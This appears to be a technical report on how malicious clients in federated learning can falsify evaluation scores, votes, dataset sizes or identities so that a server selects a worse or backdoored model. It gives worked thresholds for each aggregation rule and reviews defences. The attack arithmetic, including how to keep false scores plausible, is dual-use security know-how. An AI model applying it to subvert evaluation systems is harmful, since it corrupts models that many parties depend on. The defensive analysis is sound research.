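# Malicious evaluators in federated model selection: how false client reports can make a system choose a bad global model

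## How a federated system chooses a model from its clients' reports

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners, called clients, keep to themselves. The clients might be ten hospitals or several million phones, and a central server coordinates their work. The test data usually stays with the clients too, so the server often has to choose between versions of the model based on what the clients report. A client acting as an evaluator tests a model on its own data and sends back a result that the server can't easily check. A malicious evaluator knowingly reports a false score or vote. If the false reports influence the choice enough, the server adopts a worse model than it could have had.

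### One round of training

A round begins when the server sends the current global model to the clients. What travels is the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Each client trains the model further on its private data and returns the altered parameters, and the server merges the returned versions into a new global model. The simplest way to merge them, as Németh, Lozano and colleagues set out in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), is an average in which each client counts in proportion to its data:

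$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\theta_i^{t}$$

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters that client *i* returns in round *t*, |Dᵢ| for the number of examples it holds, and |D| for the total over all N clients. The parameters from a client with 200 of 1,000 examples get a weight of one fifth in the new model. FedAvg, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks a random subset of clients for each round. Each of them can make several passes over its data before returning its parameters, which reduces communication. Rounds repeat until the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, stops falling.

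### Why there are several models to choose from

The global model changes every round, so even a single training run produces several models to choose from. The last one may not be the best. *Federated Learning for Personalized Humor Recognition* (2020) treats every round's model as a candidate. Each user's device computes the model's validation loss, the server averages the losses over all users, and the model with the lowest average becomes the final model.

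Training with different hyperparameters produces more candidate models. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). *FedPop* (Chen, Krompass and colleagues, 2023) trains several models in parallel and repeatedly replaces the settings of the weak ones with altered copies of the settings of the strong ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it tried 45 settings for the server and more than 1,000 for the clients, while plain random search tried five of each. The server can also get two candidates from one round by merging the same updates in two ways, such as with a plain average and with a rule that drops outliers.

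A server with a good test set could choose a model without relying on clients' reports. *Flotilla* (2025), a software framework for federated learning, typically validates models on held-out data at the server. But in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023) consider it a strong assumption that the server holds test data, and an impractical one in many settings. For example, the reference experiments in *CovFedAvg* (2026) need two separate sets of labelled public data, one for calibration and one for validation, and the calibration set has to represent the clients' combined data. The alternative it names is to query the clients for their losses, which requires more communication and exposes more statistics.

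*Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (2022) reviews other possible sources of validation data. Historical data from before the federation becomes outdated. Clients could donate some examples, but that would break the promise that data stays local. If no suitable public data exists, the remaining options are to have each client set aside part of its own data for validation or to appoint certain clients as full-time validators. Under both options, clients do the measuring.

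### What evaluators send back

In the evaluation step, the server sends one or more candidate models to the evaluators. Each evaluator runs them on held-out local data, compares the predictions with the true labels, and sends back a report. In Flower, a widely used open-source framework, the client's evaluation function loads the server's parameters, tests them on the local test set, and returns the loss, the number of test examples, and the accuracy.

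Reports come in four kinds. Suppose that one evaluator has tested candidates A, B and C:

| Kind of report | What the evaluator might send | Usual selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81, 0.79, 0.64 | Highest average, or highest median |
| Loss | 0.55, 0.61, 1.20 | Lowest average |
| Preferred model | "A" | Most votes |
| Accept or reject | accept, accept, reject | Enough acceptances to pass a threshold |

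Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, whereas a loss such as cross-entropy has no upper limit, which matters a good deal once somebody lies. Under a plurality vote the candidate that most evaluators name wins, even without a majority. Some schemes let evaluators name several. Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi (2025), in *DP-Hype*, have each client try 100 hyperparameter settings and vote for its best five, and the setting with the most votes wins. Their reason for allowing five is that a good compromise may be many clients' second or third choice and hardly anyone's first. (Their clients score models that they train locally with each setting, so the vote is over settings and not over finished global models.)

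Having every client test every model takes many evaluations, so designers look for ways to run fewer. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025), a case study on aircraft engines in which clients score each other's local models, describes both a full policy and a random one that requires less testing. Under the random policy, the server sends each model to one randomly chosen client, and the loss that client reports becomes the model's entire score.

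### The weighted average and its weights

The commonest rule for scores is a weighted average. If evaluator *i* gives candidate *j* the score sᵢⱼ and carries the weight wᵢ, the candidate's overall score is

$$S_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the server takes the candidate with the highest S (or the lowest, if the scores are losses). Equal weights treat every client alike. Weights equal to the number of local test examples treat every example alike, which matches the usual training objective. For accuracy this second choice gives exactly the figure that a central test on the pooled data would give, since a client's accuracy times its number of examples is its number of correct predictions, and those simply add up.

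For other measures, the average of the clients' scores can differ from the score a central evaluation would give. *FLAM* (Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in federations of four participants, all reporting truthfully, and found gaps of up to 0.39 for weighted precision on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.26 for the R² score on solar-power forecasts. It proposes that clients send raw counts, such as true and false positives per class, from which the server computes the measure. This removes the arithmetical error, but the server depends just as much on the clients, because they still supply the counts.

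A client can falsify its weight as well as its score. By default, Flower weights clients by their number of examples, which each client's own code reports. The example server code in Flower's *Aggregate evaluation results* multiplies each client's accuracy by this number. If 100 clients have 100 test examples each, each client has 1% of the weight. If one of them claims to have 10,000 examples and nobody checks, its share rises to just over half. Equal weights prevent this, but they also give a client with a handful of examples as much influence as one with thousands.

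Even when all evaluators are honest, the chosen model can depend on the rule used to combine their scores. Suppose three evaluators score model A at 0.80 and model B at 0.78, while two others, whose data looks different, score A at 0.50 and B at 0.75. A wins the vote by three to two and has the higher median, but B has the higher average, 0.768 against 0.68. Either choice is defensible, since B does tolerably on the minority's data, where A does badly, but the vote doesn't count the size of that gap.

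### Honest reports and bad choices

Data that differs in this way from client to client is called heterogeneous. This is normal in federated learning, because people type differently and hospitals see different patients. *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) examines heterogeneity as one of several sources of error. The clients in its experiments don't lie, so the paper studies how often a server picks poor settings merely because its evidence is thin or noisy.

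The study used two image datasets, CIFAR10 and FEMNIST (handwritten characters), and two text datasets, from StackOverflow and Reddit, with validation pools ranging from 100 clients for CIFAR10 to about 10,000 for Reddit. For each dataset, it trained models under 128 random settings of five hyperparameters. It then simulated many searches, each of which drew 16 of these settings, scored them on a subset of the validation clients, and kept the setting that scored best. It measured the error of that choice on all the validation clients, including those used to make it, so there was no wholly separate test set. If anything, this overlap would make the results look a little better than they are.

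Sampling fewer evaluators raised the median error of the chosen model by up to 8% on CIFAR10 and up to 2% on the other three datasets. The increase was larger in unlucky cases, with the upper quartile of error on CIFAR10 rising by 12%. Sampling about 100 clients was enough to come close to the result of a full evaluation, which is fairly encouraging for a system with millions of phones but less so for one with 30 hospitals. Extra training did not make up for evaluating on too few clients, and the gap between sampled and full evaluation widened as the search used more of its training budget.

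To isolate the effect of heterogeneity, Kuo and colleagues reshuffled the validation data between clients so that every client's data looked alike, and compared this with the original partition. The reshuffling made no difference when every client evaluated, but when only a sample did, the server chose worse models if the data was heterogeneous. It chose much worse ones when the sample was biased. In one test, clients were more likely to evaluate a model if it already did well on their data, as might happen if owners of better phones are online more often. At low sampling rates, the error on CIFAR10 then reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

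Another of their measurements probably explains this. On CIFAR10 and Reddit, several settings produced models that performed poorly overall but made no errors on some clients. If nearly all of a client's photographs show trucks, a model that always answers "truck" will score very well on that client. So an honest evaluator can report a perfect score for a useless model, and the server cannot conclude from that score alone that someone is cheating.

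Differential privacy also adds random noise to each score the server publishes, so that an observer can hardly tell whether any one client took part. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more privacy and more noise. Kuo and colleagues added noise of scale M/(ε|S|) to each average accuracy, where M is the number of evaluations in the whole search and |S| is the number of clients in each evaluation. With 16 settings, 100 clients and ε = 1, the scale is 0.16, or 16 percentage points, far more than the few points that may separate two good settings. At ε = 0.1 it is 1.6, wider than the whole range of possible accuracies. Consistent with these figures, the search did about as well as picking settings at random when ε was 1 and under 1% of clients were sampled. At ε = 0.1, it often failed on CIFAR10 even with all 100 clients evaluating, and the other datasets needed at least 30% of their clients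 to avoid similar failures.

Kuo and colleagues also tested search methods that drop weak settings early, based on quick, partial evaluations. Each early cut is another decision that a bad score can make wrong. On each dataset, one of these methods was the best with clean scores but the worst with a 1% sample and even mild privacy noise (ε = 100).

Their remedy is to tune on public proxy data at the server and use the clients only for the final training. Tuning on a well-matched proxy did about as well as tuning on the clients' data, but a badly matched one could do worse than random choice. *Generalizable Hyperparameter Optimization for Federated Learning on Non-IID Cancer Images* (2026) similarly tunes centrally on one dataset and reuses the settings in federated training. This approach also guards against false client reports, because the choice no longer depends on what clients report.

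Later work supports parts of this account but does not repeat the experiments. Chen and colleagues describe the same bias in scores from whichever clients are active, and they average each candidate's scores over several rounds, giving recent rounds more weight. This should reduce errors that vary from round to round, but it would not remove the error from a client that lies in the same way every round.

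In the closest comparison, Liebenow and colleagues split 250 clients into small groups, so that only two or three clients scored each of 100 settings. The choice was no better than guessing on MNIST (handwritten digits), even without privacy noise and in a case picked to favour the scheme. When every client instead evaluated every setting and sent votes, the result stayed close to the best available setting on similarly distributed data, even with small privacy budgets. They also replaced the votes with raw accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and heterogeneous data, and found that the choice got worse once ε was 3 or lower. A vote adds a full point to the total, while an accuracy of 0.6 adds only 0.6 under the same noise. These results look better than what Kuo and colleagues found at ε = 1, but the two groups use different versions of the privacy guarantee and score different things,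 so their values of ε are not directly comparable. It is safer to conclude that the form of the report and the number of evaluators both matter a great deal, even when every client is honest.

### Lying about a model and damaging a model

Research on attacks in federated learning has mostly not examined false evaluation reports. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, describes malicious clients as typically altering their training data or their updates. Sending harmful updates is called model poisoning, and the averaging step gives clients who do it considerable power. A client that knew every other client's update could replace the entire global model. Near the end of training, when updates barely change between rounds, a client can estimate the sum of the others' updates by subtracting its own contribution from the previous global model.

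A false report changes which candidate model the server picks, or the server's assessment of that model, without changing the candidates themselves. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), for example, the malicious client does not attack during a warm-up phase, then starts to manipulate the loss it reports.

One client can both poison training and falsify its evaluations, and an attacker has reason to combine them because evaluation can be a defence against poisoning. Németh and colleagues describe a system that tests each client's update on validation data at the server and gives poor updates less weight; it kept its performance with 10 of 50 clients sending malicious updates. Where the server has no such data and clients do the testing, a poisoner can report good results for its own update. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with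 Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) simulates a similar attack, with 40% of 200 clients malicious. Each attacker sends roughly the reverse of its true update and, to stay plausible, reports a loss between the honest average and one standard deviation below it. The defence being tested reduced the attackers' influence to zero, and reporting below-average losses delayed this by only about six rounds. However, those attackers sent harmful updates that the defence could detect, whereas a client that trains honestly and lies only in its evaluations would not be exposed by inspecting its updates.

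## How false scores change which model wins

An attacker who controls some of the evaluators wants the server to adopt the worst candidate model. How many evaluators the attacker needs depends heavily on the server's selection rule. With 100 evaluators and five candidates, the attacker can need only a handful under one rule and more than half under another.

### What the attacker knows and can do

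A malicious evaluator can learn most of what it needs by testing the candidates properly on its own data and identifying the worst one before deciding what to report. A hundred labelled examples are nearly always enough to distinguish a model with 70% accuracy from one with 87%. They aren't enough to reliably distinguish 88% from 89%, but confusing those two makes little difference to the attack. If the evaluator's data is unusual, its ranking may differ from the overall one, though several colluding evaluators can reduce that error by comparing results.

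Published threat models usually assume a stronger attacker than this. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* assumes that Byzantine clients, which may behave arbitrarily and coordinate with each other, know everything about the system and can send any loss along with any update. That is a sensible assumption for testing a defence, but attackers can lie about scores without knowing so much. When the server averages accuracies, the most effective lie is the same whatever the honest evaluators report.

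To promote a candidate, malicious evaluators give it the top score and every other candidate the bottom score. If evaluators vote instead, the malicious ones should all vote for the same candidate. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, simulate this as the "Worst" attack, in which every malicious client votes for the model with the highest loss. In their "Random" attack, each malicious client votes for a random model other than the best. They report that Random was less effective in most cases, but their results look more mixed. In tests on handwritten characters with 60% of the clients malicious, the final accuracy of a logistic-regression model never differed by more than 0.01 between the two attacks. Random did more damage to a neural network under one type of poisoned update, leaving its accuracy at 0.60, compared with 0.72 under Worst. This may be because the vote in *LiD-FL*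 decides which model to drop from a list the server keeps, so a vote for any model except the best helps the attacker. When the vote elects a single winner, scattered votes are mostly wasted.

An attacker can also gain influence without changing the scores it reports. It can overstate the size of its dataset if the server weights evaluators by dataset size, or it can register many false identities (a Sybil attack).

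Some attackers may want the system to choose a backdoored model rather than the least accurate one. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses, and *CrowdGuard* is a defence against it. A backdoored candidate can be almost as accurate as a clean one, which makes it easy to promote with false scores, because the difficulty depends on the gap in measured accuracy and not on how much harm the model does afterwards.

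### Averaged accuracies

The thresholds and worked numbers from here on were calculated for this report from the selection rules, except where a paper is named. They all use the same example, which has 100 evaluators and five candidate models with true accuracies of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.70. The first calculations assume that all honest evaluators report exactly these figures.

| Selection rule and honest behaviour | Liars needed to elect the 0.87 model | Liars needed to elect the 0.70 model |
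|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 3 | 17 |
| Most votes, honest votes split evenly over the top four | 2 | 21 |
| Most votes, honest votes all for the 0.90 model | 51 | 51 |
| Highest median, identical honest scores | 50 | 50 |
| Highest median, honest scores spread over a band 0.20 wide | 14 | 50 |

Call the malicious fraction β and the accuracy gap between the best candidate and the promoted one Δ. With equal weights, the promoted candidate gets its true accuracy from a fraction 1 − β of the evaluators and a score of 1 from the rest. The best candidate gets its true accuracy from the honest evaluators and 0 from the liars. Writing a_p and a_b for the two true accuracies, the promoted candidate wins when

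$$(1-\beta)\,a_p + \beta > (1-\beta)\,a_b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \beta > \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

For the 0.87 model, Δ is 0.03 and the threshold is 2.9%. With three liars, its average score is 0.8739, just above the best model's 0.8730. For the 0.70 model, Δ is 0.20 and the threshold is about 16.7%. Seventeen liars raise its average to 0.751 and lower the best model's to 0.747. The 0.89 model needs only one liar to rank first.

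The attacker's choice of model therefore depends on how many liars it has. With three to 16 liars, the worst it can do is install the 0.87 model, a loss of three percentage points for the federation. With 17, the worst-case loss rises to 20 points. Rearranging the formula shows that a fraction β of liars can overcome any gap smaller than β/(1 − β), which is 0.11 for 10% liars and 0.25 for 20%. A server can also limit the damage by offering only good candidates, since the liars can only elect a model that the server offers.

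False reports change the winner mostly by lowering the scores of good models. One client can move a candidate's average accuracy by at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of evaluators, as Kuo and colleagues note in calculating how much privacy noise to add. But a client can raise an honest score of 0.90 by only 0.10, while it can lower that score by 0.90. If malicious evaluators gave the promoted model a 1 and scored the others truthfully, it would take 24 of them to make the 0.87 model win and 67 to make the 0.70 model win. If they scored the promoted model truthfully and gave the others 0, it would take only four and 23. A server that looks only for suspiciously high scores would therefore miss the false low scores, which have more effect.

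Scores of 0 and 1 are easy to notice, so a careful attacker would keep its reports plausible. If the malicious evaluators score the promoted model s higher than the others, the threshold becomes Δ/(s + Δ). Suppose they report 0.95 for the promoted model and 0.60 for the others, so s is 0.35. The attacker then needs eight evaluators to elect the 0.87 model and 37 to elect the 0.70 one. A server can also keep s small by limiting reports to a narrow range, but too narrow a range would cut off honest scores from clients with unusual data.

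All of these figures apply when every evaluator takes part in every selection. If the server samples evaluators instead, the share of liars varies from sample to sample. Ten liars among 100 evaluators can't elect the 0.70 model when everyone reports. But if the server draws ten evaluators at random, two liars are enough, and about 26% of draws include at least two. These failures add to the errors that small samples cause even when everyone is honest.

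### Inflated weights and invented evaluators

When the server weights evaluators by dataset size, β becomes the liars' share of the total weight, which they can inflate by overstating how much data they have. *Federated Learning* (2021), a signal-processing survey, calls this influence over the server's processing a unique challenge of federated learning.

A lying evaluator can change which model wins without claiming an absurd number of test examples. Suppose that each of 100 evaluators has 500 examples and only one evaluator lies. The honest evaluators have 49,500 examples in total, and the liar has to claim more than Δ times that number. It can get the 0.87 model selected by claiming 1,486 examples, about three times as many as it has. To get the 0.70 model selected, it has to claim 9,901, about twenty times as many as it has.

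*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) distinguishes two forms of this "weight attack". A client with an ordinary dataset can claim a much larger one, or a client with very little data can claim an ordinary amount. The second is harder to detect because all the declared sizes look alike, so the experiments test that one. They use 20 clients training on CIFAR-10, where honest clients have 2,500 images each and attackers have 100, but all count equally. When 40% of clients were attackers, accuracy fell by about 20% under two defences that remove outlying updates, whereas two standard poisoning attacks reduced it by only 2% to 5%.

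These results concern training, where an attacker with 100 images does harm by sending a poor update. Claiming a modest amount of data may be even more useful to an attacker in evaluation. An evaluator with hardly any test data can invent its scores as easily as one with thousands of examples, and if it claims to have an ordinary amount, it gets an ordinary weight and doesn't stand out.

When all evaluators have equal weight, a client gains nothing by overstating the size of its dataset, but it gains more by creating extra identities. These fake evaluators add to the total instead of replacing honest ones, so an attacker needs slightly more of them than before. With 100 honest evaluators, four fake ones are enough to elect the 0.87 model and 21 are enough to elect the 0.70 model. Even a rule that only a majority can defeat offers limited protection if identities are easy to create. Liu and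 colleagues give Sybil attacks as their reason for not assuming an honest majority.

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) lists the cost of injecting 850 fake clients as $850 and the cost of taking over 170 real ones as $17,000. At those prices, the 21 fakes would cost $21, and corrupting 17 of the existing 100 evaluators would cost $1,700. The paper studies harmful updates, for which compromised clients did more damage. When 5% of clients were malicious, compromised ones lowered accuracy by 3.03 points and fake ones by 1.44. That advantage probably shrinks a great deal for false scores, because a fake evaluator needs no data of its own once one member of the group has worked out which candidate to promote.

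### Losses without a cap

The accuracy threshold depends on every report being between 0 and 1. Losses have no upper limit, so if the server averages the raw values, one malicious evaluator can decide which model wins, however many evaluators are honest.

Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin (2022) make this point about a closely related problem in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks*. A server wants to find the best of K options, and each client reports its average local reward from each one. The server averages the reports and eliminates options that look poor. A single Byzantine client can report honestly on every option except the best one, for which it sends minus infinity. The average for the best option then goes to minus infinity, so the server eliminates it, and recruiting more clients doesn't help.

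The attacker doesn't need to report an infinite loss. Suppose 99 honest evaluators each report a loss of 0.35 for the 0.90 model and 0.95 for the 0.70 model. Together, their reports favour the better model by 99 × 0.60 = 59.4. One malicious evaluator can reverse this by reporting 0 for the 0.70 model, which is the worst, and 60 for each of the others, because 60 exceeds 59.4. The average loss becomes 0.9405 for the worst model and 0.9465 for the best, so a server that selects the lowest average loss chooses the worst model. These averages look normal, but a server that inspected the individual reports would notice the 60 at once.

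Capping the reported losses restores a threshold of the same form as before. If the server cuts every reported loss to at most C, and the true gap in loss is δ, the attackers need a fraction above δ/(C + δ). With a cap of 5, the attack in this example needs 11 liars. A natural cap for a ten-class problem is about 2.3, the cross-entropy of a model that gives every class the same probability, and the attack then needs 21. However, a confidently wrong model can have an honest loss well above 2.3, and the cap would hide how bad it was.

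### Plurality votes

A vote is in effect a score of 1 for one candidate and 0 for all the others. The liars were already reporting such scores, so voting gives them no extra influence, but it gives honest evaluators as much influence as the liars. An honest evaluator's vote favours the 0.90 model over the 0.87 model by a full point, instead of the 0.03 difference in reported accuracy.

So if all the honest evaluators vote for the best model, the attackers need more votes than the entire honest group. That means 51 of 100, or 50 and a lucky tie-break. But the honest evaluators have to agree, and with several good candidates they may well not. Suppose that there are K candidates and the honest votes divide evenly over the K − 1 that the attacker isn't promoting. Each of those receives a share (1 − β)/(K − 1), and the promoted model wins when

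$$\beta > \frac{1-\beta}{K-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \beta > \frac{1}{K}$$

With five candidates, the threshold is 20%. If 21 evaluators lie, the 79 honest votes split 20, 20, 20 and 19, and the 0.70 model wins with 21 votes even though no honest evaluator voted for it. More good candidates make the attack easier because they divide the honest votes further. With 20 candidates, just over 5% of evaluators can be enough to change the winner.

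A roughly even split among honest evaluators is an unfavourable but plausible case. The top four models differ in accuracy by only 0.01 from one to the next. In the FEMNIST data used by Kuo and colleagues, the average evaluator had 203 images, and an accuracy of 0.90 measured on that many images has a standard error of about 0.02. The errors for two models tested on the same images partly cancel, so the ranking is somewhat more reliable than this suggests. However, heterogeneous data divides honest evaluators further.

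Less extreme splits lie in between. If the most popular honest choice gets a share h of the honest votes and the promoted model gets none, the attackers need β above h/(1 + h). When the honest votes split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among the top four models, the 0.70 model wins with 29 liars. Few of the clients who voted for other models would have preferred the 0.70 model to the one that would have won without the attack, but a plurality vote doesn't record second choices.

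*Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) allows the server to put only two candidates to a vote, because with more of them the honest votes can split and a minority of Byzantine clients can win. Even with two candidates, requiring half the votes relies on honest clients making no mistakes. *CrowdGuard* (2022) gives the example of a majority vote in which 49% of the clients are adversarial and approve every poisoned model. One honest client's mistaken vote can then be enough for a poisoned model to pass.

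Letting evaluators name several candidates also reduces splitting. In the five-candidate example, suppose each honest evaluator names two of the top four, with the choices again evenly spread, while each liar names only the 0.70 model. The attack now takes 34 liars instead of 21. If honest evaluators name all four good models, it takes 51, but those four models then tie on honest votes, and a very small group of liars can decide which of them wins. Whether that matters depends on whether it is more important to avoid a disastrous choice or a slightly inferior one.

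### Medians when honest evaluators agree

The median is the middle score after sorting, so the size of a false score doesn't matter, only which side of the middle it falls on. *Federated Learning*, the 2021 survey, gives a simple rule: if more than half of the values lie within some range, the median lies within it too. When all honest evaluators report the same accuracy for a candidate, that range is a single point, so up to 49 liars out of 100 can't change the candidate's median, whatever scores they report.

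At 50 liars the protection ends abruptly, and the 0.70 model wins. Its two middle scores are 0.70 and 1, which are conventionally averaged to give a median of 0.85. The 0.90 model's middle scores are 0 and 0.90, which give a median of 0.45.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the average and the median. The server discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores for each candidate and averages the rest. If it discards 20 at each end and the honest scores are identical, the first 20 liars have no effect. Each additional liar affects an average of only 60 scores, so the protection then weakens quickly. The attack takes 22 liars for the 0.87 model and 31 for the 0.70 model.

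### Why varied data weakens the median

Honest evaluators with heterogeneous data report a spread of scores for each candidate. False reports at one end of the spread push the middle of the combined list towards the other honest scores. Suppose that a fraction β of the reports are liars' scores above every honest one. Half of the combined list must lie below the median, and all of that half is honest, so the median sits at the honest quantile q for which (1 − β)q = 0.5. (The quantile 0.6, for example, is the score that 60% of honest reports fall below.) If the liars all report below the honest scores instead, the condition is β + (1 − β)q = 0.5. The attackers can therefore move the median anywhere between the honest quantiles

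$$\frac{0.5-\beta}{1-\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.5}{1-\beta}$$

and no further. With 10% liars, this is the range from 0.44 to 0.56. With 20% it is 0.375 to 0.625, and with 40% it is 0.17 to 0.83. Attackers use both ends at once. They lift the promoted model to its upper quantile and push every other model down to its lower one, and they win if the first is higher than the second.

For a concrete case, let the honest scores for each model spread evenly over a band 0.20 wide, centred on the model's true accuracy. The 0.90 model then gets scores from 0.80 to 1.00, and the 0.87 model gets scores from 0.77 to 0.97. If the width of the band is w, the condition for the promoted model to win works out at

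$$\beta > \frac{\Delta}{w+\Delta}$$

as long as β is below one half. This is the threshold for averages with w in place of 1. The median limits a liar's pull to the width of the honest disagreement, which is a real improvement when the disagreement is small and much less of one when it isn't. With w = 0.20, the attackers need 14 evaluators to elect the 0.87 model, compared with three under averaging and 50 when honest scores are identical. The 0.70 model still takes 50, because its honest scores reach only from 0.60 to 0.80 and never overlap with those of the best model.

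The reason for the spread also matters. Suppose some clients have harder data and score every model lower by the same amount. Each honest evaluator still ranks the 0.90 model first, so overturning a plurality vote takes 51 liars. With the median, only 14 liars are needed to make the 0.87 model win, because the server computes each candidate's median separately and ignores which scores came from the same evaluator. Comparing candidates within each evaluator's report before combining the results would avoid this particular weakness.

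A lopsided spread is worse. Suppose the 0.70 model, like some of the poor ones in Kuo and colleagues' study, is perfect on certain clients. It scores 1.00 on 40% of honest evaluators and 0.50 on the other 60%, while the 0.90 model scores 0.90 everywhere. With no liars, the worse model's median is 0.50 and it loses. With 18 liars, there are 82 honest evaluators, about 33 of whom honestly report a perfect score. Adding the liars' reports makes 51 scores of 1.00 out of 100, so the worse model's median rises to 1.00 and it wins. A vote does no better here, because the same 33 honest evaluators would also vote for that model.

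Collecting reports from more evaluators doesn't solve the problem, because the quantiles depend on the malicious fraction, not the number of evaluators. Demirel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a more elaborate rule. Their server divides the clients into groups, averages the scores in each group and takes the median of the group averages. There must be enough groups that most contain no Byzantine client. In their example, ten clients, two of them attackers, form five groups of two, so the attackers can spoil at most two groups. The method tolerates any malicious fraction below one half if the server knows an upper limit on that fraction in advance. But groups that small can't average away the differences between clients, which leaves an error margin, ω, that they call unavoidable. The method may fail to eliminate an option that is worse than the best by less than ω. Adding clients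 or taking more measurements per client doesn't reduce this margin.

With 20% attackers and groups of two, the formula for this margin, ω, gives about 12.5 times σ_c, the parameter for how much clients differ. A band 0.20 wide corresponds to a σ_c of about 0.058, so ω comes to 0.72, more than the gap between any two candidates worth comparing. In practice the attackers would achieve far less. By the quantile formula, if 20% of clients lie, they can overcome a gap of 0.05 in a simple median over a large group with the same spread. The formal bound is very cautious because it has to hold with high probability for every option and every round of reports.

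*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies another problem with the same structure, with classes in place of candidate models. Each client applies its own model to an input and reports a probability for every class, and the server combines the reports and picks the top class. The paper shows with a small counterexample that the server can estimate the honest clients' average scores accurately and still pick the wrong class. If the honest averages for the top two classes are 0.50 and 0.49, estimates of 0.49 and 0.50 are each off by only 0.01 but reverse the order.

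They prove that a trimmed mean chooses safely whenever the top class's lead exceeds the honest disagreement by a factor that grows with the fraction of attackers. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the factor is about 2.6. Applied by analogy to accuracies, with the same band of 0.20, the result requires a lead of 0.15. The 0.90 model leads the 0.70 model by 0.20, so the 0.70 model can't overtake it, but there is no such guarantee for the 0.87 model. A server with closely matched candidates and varied clients can thus rule out a disastrous choice in a single selection, but a few liars can still decide which of the good models it gets. The harm depends on how often they get to do so.

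## How much damage false reports can do over a training run

Malicious evaluators can only choose among the models that the server offers. If honest clients trained all the candidates and their accuracies are within two percentage points of each other, the worst choice lowers accuracy by at most two points, even if every evaluator lies. The candidates may well be that close late in training, when the model changes little from round to round. The damage is greater when the candidates are further apart. It can grow much larger when malicious evaluators choose again in every round, especially if they can also add a bad model of their own to the candidates.

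### The most that one choice can cost

When the server averages accuracies, the threshold worked out earlier means that liars can overcome any accuracy gap that satisfies

$$\Delta < \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the number of liars per honest evaluator. With one liar for every nine honest evaluators, the worst possible loss from a single choice is one ninth, or about 11 percentage points. Solving the threshold for the median in the same way gives wβ/(1 − β), where w is the width of the band containing the honest scores. The last column of the table uses w = 0.20, as in the earlier example.

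| Malicious fraction β | Largest loss with the highest average | Largest loss with the highest median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 11 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 25 points | 5 points |
| One third | 50 points | 10 points |

These limits come from arithmetic, and no experiment has tested them. They assume that all evaluators have equal weight and take part in every choice, that reports lie between 0 and 1, and that honest reports average out to each model's true accuracy. They also assume that the server offers a candidate with exactly the right gap. In the earlier example with five candidates, 10% liars could lower the chosen model's accuracy by at most three points.

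A plurality vote does not limit the damage in this way, because it ignores the size of the gap between models. Lying clients with enough votes to win can make the server choose the worst candidate model. If the server averages uncapped losses, a single lying client can do the same.

### Drawing evaluators at random

These formulas depend on the share of liars among the evaluators who report in a given round. With a large population of clients, the server usually asks only a few at a time, so a panel can by chance have a larger share of liars than the population. Suppose 20% of the population lies and the server draws 11 evaluators per round. The average panel has about two liars, but roughly one panel in six has four or more. With four liars and seven honest evaluators, the limit for averaged accuracies is 57 points instead of 25.

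A rule that only a majority can defeat is much safer, but a small panel weakens it too. The liars need six of the 11 places, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{11-k} \approx 0.012$$

They hold a majority in about 1.2% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 69% before rounding. Larger panels bring the risk down quickly:

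| Evaluators per round | Rounds with a majority of liars | Chance of at least one such round in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 31 | 0.01% | 1% |

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) avoids the problem by having every client take part in every round. The defences it compares need fewer than half of the updates in each round to be malicious, and a random draw sometimes breaks that condition. The same reasoning applies to votes. But full participation is hardly practical with millions of phones, and small panels do occur in practice. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), which simulates evaluators scoring the output of language models outside federated learning, uses three evaluators per round by default and runs 5,000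 rounds. If 20% of a large pool lied, liars would outnumber honest evaluators in about 520 of those rounds.

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) is more optimistic. In its scheme, a random set of clients downloads each new global model and votes on whether to accept it, and the paper assumes that most voters are honest. It argues that attackers become less likely to keep fooling all the voters as training goes on. This is true if an attacker has to succeed in every round, but if one success is enough, the attacker's chances rise with each round, because each new set of voters could have a dishonest majority.

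Honest mistakes add to the risk. If each honest evaluator has a 5% chance of voting for the attackers' candidate by mistake, the candidate wins a majority of the 11 votes in 2.8% of rounds instead of 1.2%. The chance of at least one bad round in 100 rises from 69% to about 94%.

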